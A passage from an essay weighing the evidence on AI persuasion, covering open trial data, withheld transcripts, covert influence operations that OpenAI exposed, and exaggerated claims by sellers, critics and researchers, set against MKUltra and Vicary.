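The CIA burned its MKUltra files, but anyone can download the data from the trials that pitted AI against expert persuaders and repeat the analysis. This access makes the evidence about all three kinds of claim more reliable, because a dramatic success or an error is less likely to stay hidden, but it doesn't make AI more powerful.

This openness has limits. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly to protect personal data and partly because conversations labelled with their results could be used to train AI to persuade. Companies hold the records of what happens over months of use. Linch notes that published studies lag behind the newest models, and that ethical rules stop researchers from trying everything a criminal would.

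A government could also train a persuasive AI in secret. OpenAI has exposed several covert influence operations that used ChatGPT, and according to Tadepalli, none of the five in its first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. But those are the operations OpenAI caught, and a successful one would be harder to detect, just as a successful MKUltra experiment might have left no trace.

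### Old habits in the new debate

In October 2026 Musk, whose company sells Grok, wrote that many people would be "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", perhaps including himself. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, moves from losing two hours scrolling Twitter to the fear that content made for one particular brain could make the speaker "buy whatever brand of soda you tell me to buy". The talk raises a serious question, but neither those lost hours nor Vicary's figures are evidence that content can control what people buy.

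Sellers and critics both still gain from exaggeration, as they did in 1957. A critic who compares chatbots to spies will attract more readers than one who reports a shift of two points. Careful researchers can also contribute to the exaggeration. Hackenburg and colleagues state in their summary that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money. This is accurate, but the donors were giving away parts of a £1 bonus. Linch, who worries about AI persuasion more than most, thought the study substantially overstated this result.
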